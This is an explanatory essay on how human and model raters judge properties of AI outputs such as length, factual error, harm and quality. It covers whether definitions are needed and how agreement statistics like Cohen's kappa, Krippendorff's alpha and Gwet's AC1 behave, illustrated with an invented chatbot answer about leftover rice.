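# Which properties of AI outputs raters can judge without a definition, and which need one

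## What it means to judge an output without a definition

Companies that build AI systems, and researchers who test them, often need to know things about a system's outputs that no instrument can read off. So they show the outputs to people, or to other AI models, and collect judgements. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot whether rice left on the kitchen counter overnight is still safe to eat, and the chatbot answers:

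> Great question! Rice that has sat out overnight is usually fine to eat. Just reheat it until it is steaming hot, because heat destroys any toxins that bacteria have left behind. If it smells off, though, it is always best to be safe and throw it away.

Here are five questions about this invented answer:

1. How many words does it have?
2. Is it wordy?
3. Does it contain a false statement?
4. Is it harmful?
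5. Is it good?

The answer has 47 words, and a rater who miscounts can find the mistake by recounting. It also contains a false statement, but spotting it takes some knowledge. *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium common in rice, can leave behind a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Whether the answer is wordy, harmful or good is harder to settle. "Great question!" is unnecessary and the last sentence could be half as long, yet many readers would not call a four-sentence reply wordy. Most people who follow the advice will come to no harm, but a few will be sick for a night, so whether the answer is harmful depends on how much risk a rater thinks makes advice harmful. "Good" seems to cover all of these properties, and each person has to choose how much weight to give each one.

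An *item* is one output together with its prompt. The prompt is included because it can change the rating. If the user had asked for an example of bad kitchen advice to use in a hygiene course, the same 47 words would be a good response. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) notes that whether an output counts as stereotyping may also depend on whether one looks at it alone or with its input. A *rater* is the person or model that assigns the rating, and a language model in that role is a *judge model*. A *property* is the feature that raters judge, such as length or harmfulness.

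A *definition* is a short statement of what the property's name means in the task. For the rice answer, it might say that an answer is harmful if a typical reader who follows it faces a serious risk of illness or injury. This helps only to a limited extent, because raters then have to decide which risks are serious and which readers are typical. *Guidelines* are longer instructions that apply a definition to kinds of cases, usually with examples. Here they might cover food safety, with samples of harmful and harmless answers.

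Turning a definition into guidelines for raters can take more work than a property such as word count would justify. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, follow the steps for text that demeans social groups. They start from a published definition, which refers to dehumanising or offensive associations and to threats to people's sense of security or dignity, and find that it can still be read in many ways. They therefore narrow it to linguistic patterns that a rater can count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The next steps are guidelines, which should define each pattern with examples and counterexamples, and pilot studies to reveal the remaining ambiguities.

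Ratings have three main uses, and confusion about what a property means causes a different problem in each. First, developers use ratings to train models, rewarding the kinds of answer that raters prefer. In a 2023 post about its training methods, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noted that human feedback on outputs had until then implicitly determined the values guiding a model's behaviour. If half the raters think the rice answer is harmful and half do not, the model learns from a blend of the two views that nobody chose. Second, evaluators use ratings to measure how often something happens. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a product team that wants to know how much of a search engine's output contains stereotypes. The resulting percentage means little unless one knows what the raters counted as a stereotype. Third, teams that want to replace human raters with a judge model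 use human ratings to check it, which works badly when the human raters disagree with each other.

### Word count and "too long"

It is tempting to file word count and wordiness together as two questions about length, one exact and one rough. They are different properties.

When a team asks raters for a word count without giving them a definition, the raters still use one they already share. They count the strings of letters between spaces. People learn this rule early, apply it the same way, and can state it if asked. It leaves a few cases unclear, such as whether "well-cooked" is one word or two, but a team can settle those in a line.

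To judge whether an answer is "too long," a rater has to compare its length with the length they think the question deserved, and decide where excess begins. That point is the rater's *threshold*. Two raters can both count 47 words and still disagree, because one imagines a hungry person who wants a yes or a no and the other imagines a worried parent who wants reasons. Counting more carefully will not resolve their disagreement. Thirty words is probably too long for a reply to a request for the capital of France, but 900 words is not too long when someone asked for a 900-word essay.

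If a team defined "too long" as over 40 words, its raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would be rating word count rather than judging for themselves whether an answer is too long.

### Given, needed, possible

Someone who reports that raters judged a property "without a definition" may mean that nobody gave them one, that they did not need one, or that nobody could have written one. These claims are easy to confuse, and the evidence relevant to each is very different.

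Anyone can check whether raters were given a definition by reading their instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise evaluations that start from a nebulous idea of stereotyping and, without defining it, have crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) label outputs as stereotyping or not. We can't conclude anything about the property from the omission, because the team may have thought the meaning obvious or been short of time.

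To say that raters needed no definition is to predict that they would have sorted the items in much the same way with one. This is clearly true for word count. For "harmful", one would have to compare ratings made with and without a definition. The result would depend on the items, since almost everyone will condemn instructions for poisoning a neighbour but raters may disagree about the answer on leftover rice. Whether a definition is needed also depends on the purpose of the ratings. A team looking for the worst failures can tolerate disagreement about leftovers, but a team comparing two fairly careful chatbots may have only such borderline cases to compare.

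The claim that no definition is possible is much stronger, because it is about the concept itself. People can also use it as an excuse for not having defined "good". Philosophers have long debated whether such claims are true and how people apply words they cannot define.

### Recognising what one cannot define

The philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1966 that people know "heaps of things" without being able to define the words they would use to state them. He was objecting to Plato's Socrates, who often asked people who used words like "courage" or "holiness" to say what those things were. Geach attributed two beliefs to Socrates. The first was that to know you are applying a word correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for it, and the second was that examples are no use for finding out what the word means. Geach thought the demand for a criterion was wrong, and he added that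 a set of examples may explain a word better than a formal definition does. *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf, 2004) sets out and examines his objection.

Scholars have since argued over whether Socrates held the view. Some of his defenders say he required definitions only for borderline or controversial cases, such as whether Euthyphro's father committed an unholy killing in the dialogue Geach discussed. Wolfsdorf rejects this reading of Plato, citing the *Hippias Major*, where Socrates imagines a questioner who berates him for calling anything beautiful when he cannot say what the beautiful is. Wolfsdorf may well be right about the history, but the weaker principle is more useful for planning a rating task. Raters can often judge clear cases unaided, and a definition helps most with *borderline cases*, which are close enough to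 the threshold that competent raters can place them on either side.

*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, another reply to Geach, argues that for Plato a claim to knowledge always invites a demand for an explanation. A person who picks out the right examples but cannot explain the choice therefore does not yet know that they are right, though the examples may still help that person find a definition. A rater who marks the correct items but cannot explain why would fail Plato's test, though most people who buy ratings would be very happy with the rater's work.

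Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, made the best-known suggestion about how people can recognise members of a category that have no common feature. He argued that games have no single feature in common but have overlapping similarities, like those of build, eye colour, gait and temperament among relatives. He called these family resemblances. "Good", said of chatbot answers, may work the same way. A good answer about leftover rice is accurate and cautious. A good limerick need be neither, and a good piece of code may share little with the limerick except that someone wanted it. People who have seen many examples of each can still recognise the good ones, or at least feel that they can.

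*Family Games*, an essay on the dispute, names Bernard Suits as the most famous critic of Wittgenstein's argument. In his book *The Grasshopper*, Suits answered it by defining "game" with conditions that all games, and only games, meet, so even the standard example of an indefinable concept is in dispute. Wittgenstein's argument also does not rule out the kind of definition a rating task needs, because he allowed that we can draw a boundary around a concept for a special purpose. Jonne Arjoranta, who writes on the definition of games, separates real definitions, which try to capture what a thing essentially is, from nominal ones, which concern the use of a word, and takes Wittgenstein to be arguing against the search for real ones. A definition in a rating task is nominal. A team can always write one, as the 40-word rule shows, but it may no longer describe the property the team cared about.

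This explains how one competent speaker can recognise harmful or good answers without a definition, but a rating project needs several people to recognise the same thing. Raters' confidence is a poor guide to whether they do, because a rater who finds the rice answer obviously harmful and one who finds it obviously harmless feel the same recognition. People can also attach different meanings to one word for years without noticing. Geach argued that if people agree on how to apply a word, they can look for a criterion that fits, and if they agree on a criterion, they can test examples against it. If they agree on neither, "they do not even know whether each of them means the same" by the word, and they benefit from the discussion only by accident.

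### A developer that relies on ordinary meaning

Anthropic deliberately leaves some of its most important words undefined. In *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, published in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain that when they use an ethical term without specifying it further, they generally mean it to signify "whatever it normally does when used in that context". They argue that neither people nor AI systems have to settle the definition of "goodness" or "virtue" before trying to be good, which is close to Geach's position. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses. A word left to its ordinary meaning can therefore affect which of two answers is ranked higher.

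The same document defines other words in detail. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more honest than many people expect each other to be, without even white lies, so they explain what they mean. They describe deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. They exempt statements that both sides know are not the speaker's own view, such as a persuasive essay written on request. They also define "helpfulness", warning that they do not mean naive instruction-following or pleasing the user. They give the most detail where they depart from ordinary usage, which seems a sensible rule for rating tasks as well. Raters given only the word "dishonest" cannot be expected to guess that it includes a kind remark about an ugly present.

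Askell and colleagues write that clear rules make violations easier to identify, while judgement copes better with new situations but is somewhat less predictable, transparent and evaluable. A developer may find that trade-off fair, but it is harder to accept for somebody buying ratings, because evaluability is more or less what they are paying for.

The approach also assumes that ordinary meaning is shared widely enough to rely on. The constitution acknowledges widespread ethical disagreement, and Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), reports Askell's view that the disagreement is real but that "there is a kind of shared ethic." That is easy to believe for fraud and murder. The only way to find out whether it extends to advice about leftover rice is to ask a number of people and compare their answers.

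Researchers compare *agreement*, the degree to which raters give the same item the same rating. They usually report it with statistics such as kappa and alpha, which correct for chance matches. Raters can agree on a rating that is wrong. For example, if every rater believes that reheating destroys the toxin, they will all pass the rice answer as free of error. Agreement also doesn't make ratings valid, since raters who all like "Great question!" may agree closely on which answers are good when they have actually measured friendliness.

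## How agreement between raters is measured, and how it misleads

To test whether people share an idea of harm, a team can have two raters separately mark the same 100 chatbot answers as harmful or not. The *percentage agreement* is the share of answers on which their marks match. This measure is easy to understand, but some of the agreement is due to chance. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, point out that two raters who do not know which property they are looking for will agree on about half of the items if they can only answer yes or no.

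Most other measures subtract an estimate of the agreement expected by chance, and the result is called *chance-corrected agreement*. They differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement, and the differences are large enough to change a team's conclusion about whether a property needs a definition.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the best-known correction, kappa, in 1960. It applies to two raters who sort the same items into categories:

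κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the percentage agreement, written as a fraction. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater answered at random while keeping their own overall rates of yes and no. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every item, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 answers is wordy (Property A). Both say yes to 45, both say no to 45, and they split on the other ten, with each rater saying yes to five of those. They therefore agree on 0.90 of the answers. Each rater says yes to half of the answers, so they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 of them. Kappa divides the raters' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

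### More raters and longer scales

Many projects use more than two raters, and many ask how harmful an answer is instead of whether it is harmful. Statisticians have adapted kappa to both situations.

*Fleiss' kappa* (1971) works for any fixed number of raters, N. For each item, it uses the share of pairs of raters who agree:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where nᵢⱼ is the number of raters who put item i in category j. If four raters out of five call the answer about leftover rice harmful, the share is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.60. The average over all items takes the place of Pₒ in Cohen's formula. For Pₑ, one squares each category's overall share of the ratings and adds up the squares. Every item must have the same number of ratings.

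*Weighted kappa*, which Cohen added in 1968, is for two raters and an ordered scale. On a five-point scale of harm, raters who choose 1 and 2 are closer than raters who choose 1 and 5, but ordinary kappa counts both pairs simply as disagreeing. The weighted version is

κ_w = 1 − Σ w·o / Σ w·e

where o is the observed share of items with a given pair of ratings, e is the share that chance would produce, and w is the penalty for that pair. With linear weights, the gap between 1 and 5 costs four times as much as the gap between 1 and 2. With quadratic weights it costs sixteen times as much, so two raters who seldom choose the same number can still have a high coefficient if they are rarely far apart. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted coefficients may suit many language tasks better than plain ones, but that the values are even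 harder to interpret.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is the most flexible of these measures. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, notes that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or scores. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For categories, the distance is usually 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For scores, it can be the squared difference. Alpha estimates chance agreement from all the raters' answers pooled together, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rates. For Property A this makes no visible difference, and alpha is also 0.80.

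### When the property is rare

Now suppose the same two raters judge the same 100 answers for harm (Property B). Both say yes to two answers and no to 88, and they again split on ten, five each way. Agreement is 90%, as before. But each rater says yes to only seven answers, and two raters who labeled answers at random at those rates would agree on about 87% of them (0.07² + 0.93²). The observed agreement is only about three percentage points above chance, out of a possible 13, so kappa drops to about 0.23.

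The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another coefficient, *AC1*, to avoid this drop. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance:

Pₑ = Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

K is the number of categories and πₖ is the share of all ratings in category k. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only on items they find hard, and he treated a large majority for one answer as a sign that few items were hard. His estimate of chance agreement therefore shrinks as a property becomes rare, while Cohen's grows. For Property B, Gwet's estimate is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 ≈ 0.13, and AC1 is about 0.89.

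*AC2* is a version of AC1 for ordered scales, and it gives partial credit when two ratings are close but not identical. Pₒ becomes the average credit. The estimate of chance agreement becomes T × Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K(K − 1)), where T is the sum of the credits for all K × K possible pairs of ratings. If only exact matches get credit, T equals K and AC2 is the same as AC1.

| | Property A (wordy) | Property B (harmful) |
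|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 45 | 2 |
| Both raters say no | 45 | 88 |
| Raters split | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| When one rater says yes, the other does too | 90% | 29% |

The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt that kappa's 0.23 is wrong and AC1's 0.89 is right, although statisticians often call kappa's fall a paradox. When one rater calls an answer harmful, the other agrees only two times in seven. Kappa's low value can alert a team that wants to find harmful answers to this problem, but AC1's high value would not. The problem matters less if a team only wants to know whether a second rater would agree with a typical label, because that happens nine times in ten.

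AC1 does worse in an example from Lombard and colleagues. Two raters both say yes to 81 items, both say no to one, and disagree on 18, with each rater saying yes to nine of those. They agree on 82% of the items, but kappa is exactly 0. Two people who each said yes to 90% of the items at random, without reading any of them, would on average produce the same table. AC1 for this table is about 0.78.

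The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars online, and the researchers assembled their answers into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings. Because the researchers had set the lengths themselves, they could estimate how often two raters had agreed by luck and subtract it. This true agreement was almost the same when answers were evenly distributed (0.55) as when they were split 99 to 1 (0.56), but average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04. AC1 stayed near 0.6. Across all the sessions, plain percentage agreement tracked the true figure best, although it was too high by 13 points on average.

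The experiment in which raters compared the lengths of two bars is serious evidence against kappa as a general measure of agreement. However, people agree on what "longer" means, so the raters' mistakes came from poor eyesight or carelessness. Raters who disagree about harm may understand the answer equally well but have different thresholds for calling it harmful, and the experiment did not test that kind of disagreement.

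The problem is common in practice. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) asked 46 paid raters about documents that search systems had returned. When asked whether a document fully resolved the user's need, the raters said yes only 11.8% of the time, and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 on some sets of items because one rater had given every item the same answer. This forces kappa to zero. If one rater always says yes, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the other rater's rate of yeses, so kappa's numerator, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, is zero.

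Alpha can even be negative when a property is very rare. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, recorded how research papers describe the people who rated their data. Very few papers gave the raters' nation of origin, and alpha for that question was negative, which the researchers attributed to the shortage of positive cases. No paper in their sample gave the raters' political orientation, so agreement on that question was perfect but almost uninformative.

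One therefore cannot directly compare the kappas of a common and a rare property. Part of the gap between 0.80 for "wordy" and 0.23 for "harmful" comes from the *base rate*, the share of ratings in which raters say the property is present. A definition of harm would not remove that part of the gap, because it would not make harmful answers more common. Defining harm and leaving wordiness undefined may still be the right decision, but the two kappas alone are not enough to show that.

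### One property, different outputs

Two linked studies from Appen, a company that supplies human ratings, show how much agreement about harm can vary even though raters are judging the same property. In the first, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 17 trained raters scored 2,904 responses from four AI models to prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They rated each response from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written it. Alpha was 0.799 overall. By model, it was 0.818 for GPT-4o, 0.794 for Qwen VL Plus, 0.689 for Pixtral 12B and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

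The raters came from one pool and used one scale throughout, so the gap between 0.818 and 0.534 must come from the responses. The overall figure is also higher than three of the four separate ones, which can happen because a mixed set contains more responses that are easy to tell apart. A team could raise its alpha for "harmful" without training its raters, by adding some clearly harmful responses and some clearly harmless ones.

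Changing the raters can have a similar effect. Ten food-safety inspectors would probably agree more about the rice answer than ten people stopped in the street would. An agreement figure therefore applies only to a particular property, set of items and pool of raters, so "harmfulness has an alpha of 0.80" is incomplete unless the items and raters are also specified.

For the second study, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected ratings of four newer models from 12 raters and reported three measures for all eight models:

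| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | 67% | 0.912 | 0.866 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 61% | 60% | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Pixtral Large | 45% | 46% | 0.620 | 0.784 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 71% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.280 | 0.964 |
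| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.276 | 0.928 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 has the highest AC2 of the eight models and the second-lowest alpha, so the two measures lead to nearly opposite conclusions about whose responses are hardest to rate. Ford and colleagues found that when raters differed on the Claude models and GPT-5, they mostly chose neighbouring points on the scale. These small differences barely lower AC2, but they lower alpha a lot when nearly all the ratings sit at one end of the scale, because the expected disagreement is then small too.

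Rarity explains only part of the difference in alpha. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same share of "not at all harmful" ratings, 81%, but alpha was 0.936 for GPT-4o and 0.360 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's other ratings were spread fairly evenly from "mildly" to "extremely" harmful, while more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were only "mildly harmful". Responses that are mildly harmful at worst are likely to be borderline, so one would expect raters to disagree about them.

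Van Doren and Ford attributed the low alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to its refusals to answer. Raters had to flag outright refusals, and over half of the disagreements about this model were between "refusal" and "not at all harmful". But the number of refusals cannot be the reason. In the second study, raters chose "refusal" in 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o and only 13% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, yet GPT-4o had the highest alpha. Perhaps Claude's refusals were less clear-cut.

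The two papers also give different alphas for the same models. GPT-4o's alpha rose from 0.818 to 0.936 and Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell from 0.534 to 0.280, although the number of ratings was the same. The second paper does not explain the change. The alpha for Pixtral 12B, which rarely refused, barely changed, from 0.689 to 0.691, so the papers may have counted refusals differently. An alpha is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which distance they used and what they counted as a separate answer.

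### Why an average can be steadier than the raters

So far we have considered how well individual raters agree, but many projects use the average of several ratings. Averages can have high *reliability*, which means that repeating the measurement with the same or other raters would give much the same result.

Suppose that 30% of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between the items and 70% comes from the raters, for reasons such as strictness, mood or error. The reliability of a single rating is then 0.30. If ten raters judge each item and their deviations are independent, averaging leaves the 30 parts as they were and cuts the 70 parts to seven. The reliability of the average is 30 / 37, or about 0.81. The general rule is the *Spearman-Brown formula*, after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown:

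R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. The document ratings of Schmidt and colleagues fit it well. A single rater's alpha was 0.571, for which the formula predicts 0.80 with three raters. They reported 0.802 for the average of their panels, which had at least three members. (They calculated this with an *intraclass correlation*, a coefficient for numerical scores that estimates how much of the variation comes from the items.)

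The formula also gives the number of raters a team needs. To reach a reliability of 0.80, the team needs ten raters per item if r is 0.30 and 36 if r is 0.10. Average ratings of almost any property will look reliable if the team can pay enough people, so high reliability is no evidence that the raters understand the property in the same way. If half of a large pool of raters thinks the rice answer is harmful, panels of ten drawn from it will each return about five yeses, and the average will be fairly stable even though no rater thinks the answer is half harmful.

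The assumption that raters' errors are independent also matters, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the raters share, such as the mistaken belief about reheating rice. A shared error does not lower r either, because it looks the same as a feature of the item.

Which agreement figure to use depends on the decision. If a team only wants to rank two chatbots by average score, it may be able to tolerate disagreement between individual raters, provided it hires enough of them. A team deciding whether to write a definition should look at the figure for a single rater, because the average can hide the disagreement that the definition is supposed to reduce.

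### Labels such as "substantial"

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values of zero or below are "poor", those up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. They still recommended the boundaries as a useful guide.

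The verbal labels for kappa values are not much of a guide here. By these labels, agreement is "substantial" on Property A and "fair" on Property B, though the raters disagreed on ten items for each property. If the same labels are applied to AC1, agreement on Property B becomes "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1, because the two coefficients are not on the same scale.

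Other thresholds have similar problems. Lombard and colleagues found no established standard for acceptable agreement, and cite a review's conclusion that nearly everyone accepts 0.90, most people accept 0.80, and opinions differ widely below that. The document ratings of Schmidt and colleagues had an alpha of 0.571, which is below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable, but the figure for averaged ratings was 0.802, which is good under a widely used guideline.

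It is more useful to ask how large the raters' errors would have to be to produce a given coefficient. To relate agreement to error, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, took 300 time measurements that three experts had made from video and added various amounts of systematic and random error to create 4,900 imaginary raters. A team that rates chatbot answers usually has no reference measurements, but it can still work out how many of its verdicts would change with a second set of raters, which means more to most readers than calling the agreement "moderate".

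### Comparing two properties

To compare how much two properties need a definition, a team should have the same raters judge the same items for both. Otherwise, one property may have a higher agreement coefficient because its items were easier or its raters more alike. If a property is very rare, the team can add items likely to have it, but should then say that the figures describe the enriched set, not the chatbot's everyday output.

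Reports of agreement coefficients should also give each rater's base rate. If one rater calls 20 answers harmful and another calls five harmful, they probably have different thresholds. If each calls seven harmful but they choose different ones, the disagreement has another cause, and moving a threshold will not help.

Each coefficient also needs a confidence interval, the range of values that the data leave plausible. If the two raters of Property B had both said yes to two of the items they split on, kappa would have doubled, from 0.23 to 0.46. The same change to Property A would have moved it only from 0.80 to 0.84. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.68 to 0.92 for Property A and −0.09 to 0.56 for Property B, so 100 items are too few to estimate kappa precisely for Property B. Two coefficients can be compared by calculating an interval for the difference between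 them. *The effects of delayed auditory feedback*, a speech study, did this for AC1 by drawing 5,000 random samples from its data and recording the difference each time. A team with two properties can redraw its items in the same way and recalculate both coefficients for each draw.

It helps to report several coefficients for each property separately, since an average over many properties can hide one with poor agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of judge models, gives alpha, kappa and percentage agreement together because some of its questions were answered "no" almost every time. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to check 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers and found that the papers often left out agreement values, especially when the ratings were used to evaluate models. For two raters and a yes-or-no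 property, a reader can calculate every yes-or-no coefficient described here from the counts for the four combinations of answers, such as 2, 88, 5 and 5.

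## What existing ratings show, property by property

People who plan rating tasks often assume that length and facts are easy to rate, while harm and quality are hard. Testing this requires studies in which the same raters judged several properties of the same outputs. Otherwise, differences in agreement may come from the outputs rather than the properties, as they did in the Appen ratings, where alpha for harm ranged from 0.28 to 0.94 depending on the model.

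Nine studies come close to this design. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) covers models that turn data, such as weather readings or hockey results, into prose. Three researchers from the project marked every error they could find in 240 texts, with the data on screen, and sorted the errors into four kinds. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tests six models with harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language judged whether a response was a refusal, whether it was harmful or helpful, and whether the model had understood the request. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studies harms to disabled people. Four raters with experience of disability rated 175 prompts, and two raters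 judged each of the 525 responses from three models.

Two more studies concern the general quality of answers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that NVIDIA built for training models, used about 1,000 raters in the United States to score chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on five properties. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five researchers rated 30 answers from an assistant that chemists use at AstraZeneca.

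All five of these teams gave their raters written definitions or guidelines, so none of the results shows how raters judge unaided, even where agreement was high. Low agreement suggests that the guidance was not enough, unless the outputs were so alike that raters had few differences to judge.

Four other papers are useful for comparison. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) covers a chatbot that answers questions about university policy, *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) covers Hindi texts written by people and by AI models, and *SocialPersona* (2026) covers replies that models tailored to a user's social-media posts. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) covers the faults that make people dismiss a text as slop.

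| Study | Raters and items | Measure | Result by property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 3 raters, 240 texts | Alpha, errors per text | Other errors 0.71; incorrect fact 0.55; not checkable 0.53; misleading 0.03 |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | 2 raters, 720 English responses | Share of responses on which raters split | Refusal 0%; harm 4.4%; comprehension 5.6%; helpfulness 9.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, prompts | 4 raters, 175 prompts | Alpha | Disability type 0.858; harmfulness 0.632; severity 0.43 to 0.56 |
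| Kim and colleagues, responses | 2 raters each, 525 responses | Kappa | Harm 0.31 on average; 0.18 for erasure; 0.09 for pity |
| Wang and colleagues | At least 3 raters each, chatbot responses | Quadratic weighted kappa, before filtering | Correctness 0.472; helpfulness 0.465; verbosity 0.342; complexity 0.293; coherence 0.169 |
| Granqvist and colleagues | 5 raters, 30 answers | Fleiss' kappa | Completeness 0.63; relevance, clarity and staying in scope 0.12 to 0.27 |
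| *Unjamming Deferrals* | 3 raters, up to 43 answers | Alpha | Groundedness 0.894; correctness 0.687 |
| *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* | Hindi texts | Alpha | Factuality 0.776; fluency 0.769; human or AI origin 0.671; coherence 0.535 |
| *SocialPersona* | 3 raters, 30 replies | Alpha | Fluency 0.79; concreteness 0.71; coverage 0.65 |
| *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* | Marked passages | AC1 | Factuality 0.75; bias 0.73; density 0.55; coherence 0.51 |

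Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because different rows use different measures, raters and items. For a rare fault, an AC1 of 0.75 could go with a much lower alpha. Even within a row, a property that varies little between outputs tends to get a lower agreement score.

### Factual errors

Raters agree most about facts when they are given the right answer. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations (made-up claims that a model presents as fact), two raters compared the answers of 17 models with verified answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

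Even this task needed a rule for cases where a model gives a wrong answer but says it is not sure. Under the competition's guidelines, this is an error, not a hallucination. Without the rule, two raters could both know that the answer was wrong and still label it differently.

Raters of the policy chatbot in *Unjamming Deferrals* agreed less when the question was a little broader. Three raters scored each answer from 0 to 2 for groundedness, which usually means whether the source documents support the answer, and for correctness. They were unanimous on 89.7% of the answers for groundedness but only 55.8% for correctness. Their correctness scores were often split between 1 and 2, so they disagreed more about whether an answer deserved full marks than about whether it was wrong.

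Raters who have the source may still disagree when a text makes many claims. Song and colleagues calculated alpha for the label on each token (a word or piece of a word), the number of errors in each text, and each system's average number of errors per text.

| Kind of error | Token | Item | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
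| Other | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

For incorrect facts in a single text, alpha was 0.55, far below the near-perfect agreement in the hallucination competition. The higher figure of 0.81, which supports the idea that facts are easy to judge, describes averages over many texts, where one rater's oversight in one text can cancel out another's elsewhere. It is also based on only four systems in five subject areas.

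Part of the reason is probably that the raters had to find the errors before they could classify them. The weather data for each forecast averaged about 3,300 tokens, and a judge model, GPT-5.1, marked 167 incorrect facts in 48 forecasts but only ten in 48 short descriptions of Wikidata entries. The token figures are lower still, partly because raters who noticed the same error did not always mark the same words. One might mark "5000 mAh" and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". All three raters were experienced researchers on the same project, and I expect hired raters would agree less.

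Agreement about misleading statements was no better than chance at any level. The answer about leftover rice, for example, ends by advising the reader to throw the rice away if it smells off. The advice is sound, but it may falsely suggest that rice is safe if it smells fine. A rater who checks the sentence against a food-safety manual will pass it, while one who imagines how a reader would act on it may not.

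Rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers chose the items so that every kind of error would appear, and GPT-5.1 found something misleading in 32 of the 240 texts. It found "other" errors, such as faulty formatting, in only slightly more texts (40), yet alpha for those was 0.71. Averaging did not help, which suggests that the raters were applying different ideas of what misleads people and not just making random slips. Judge models also disagreed. In the weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked seven misleading passages and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 57.

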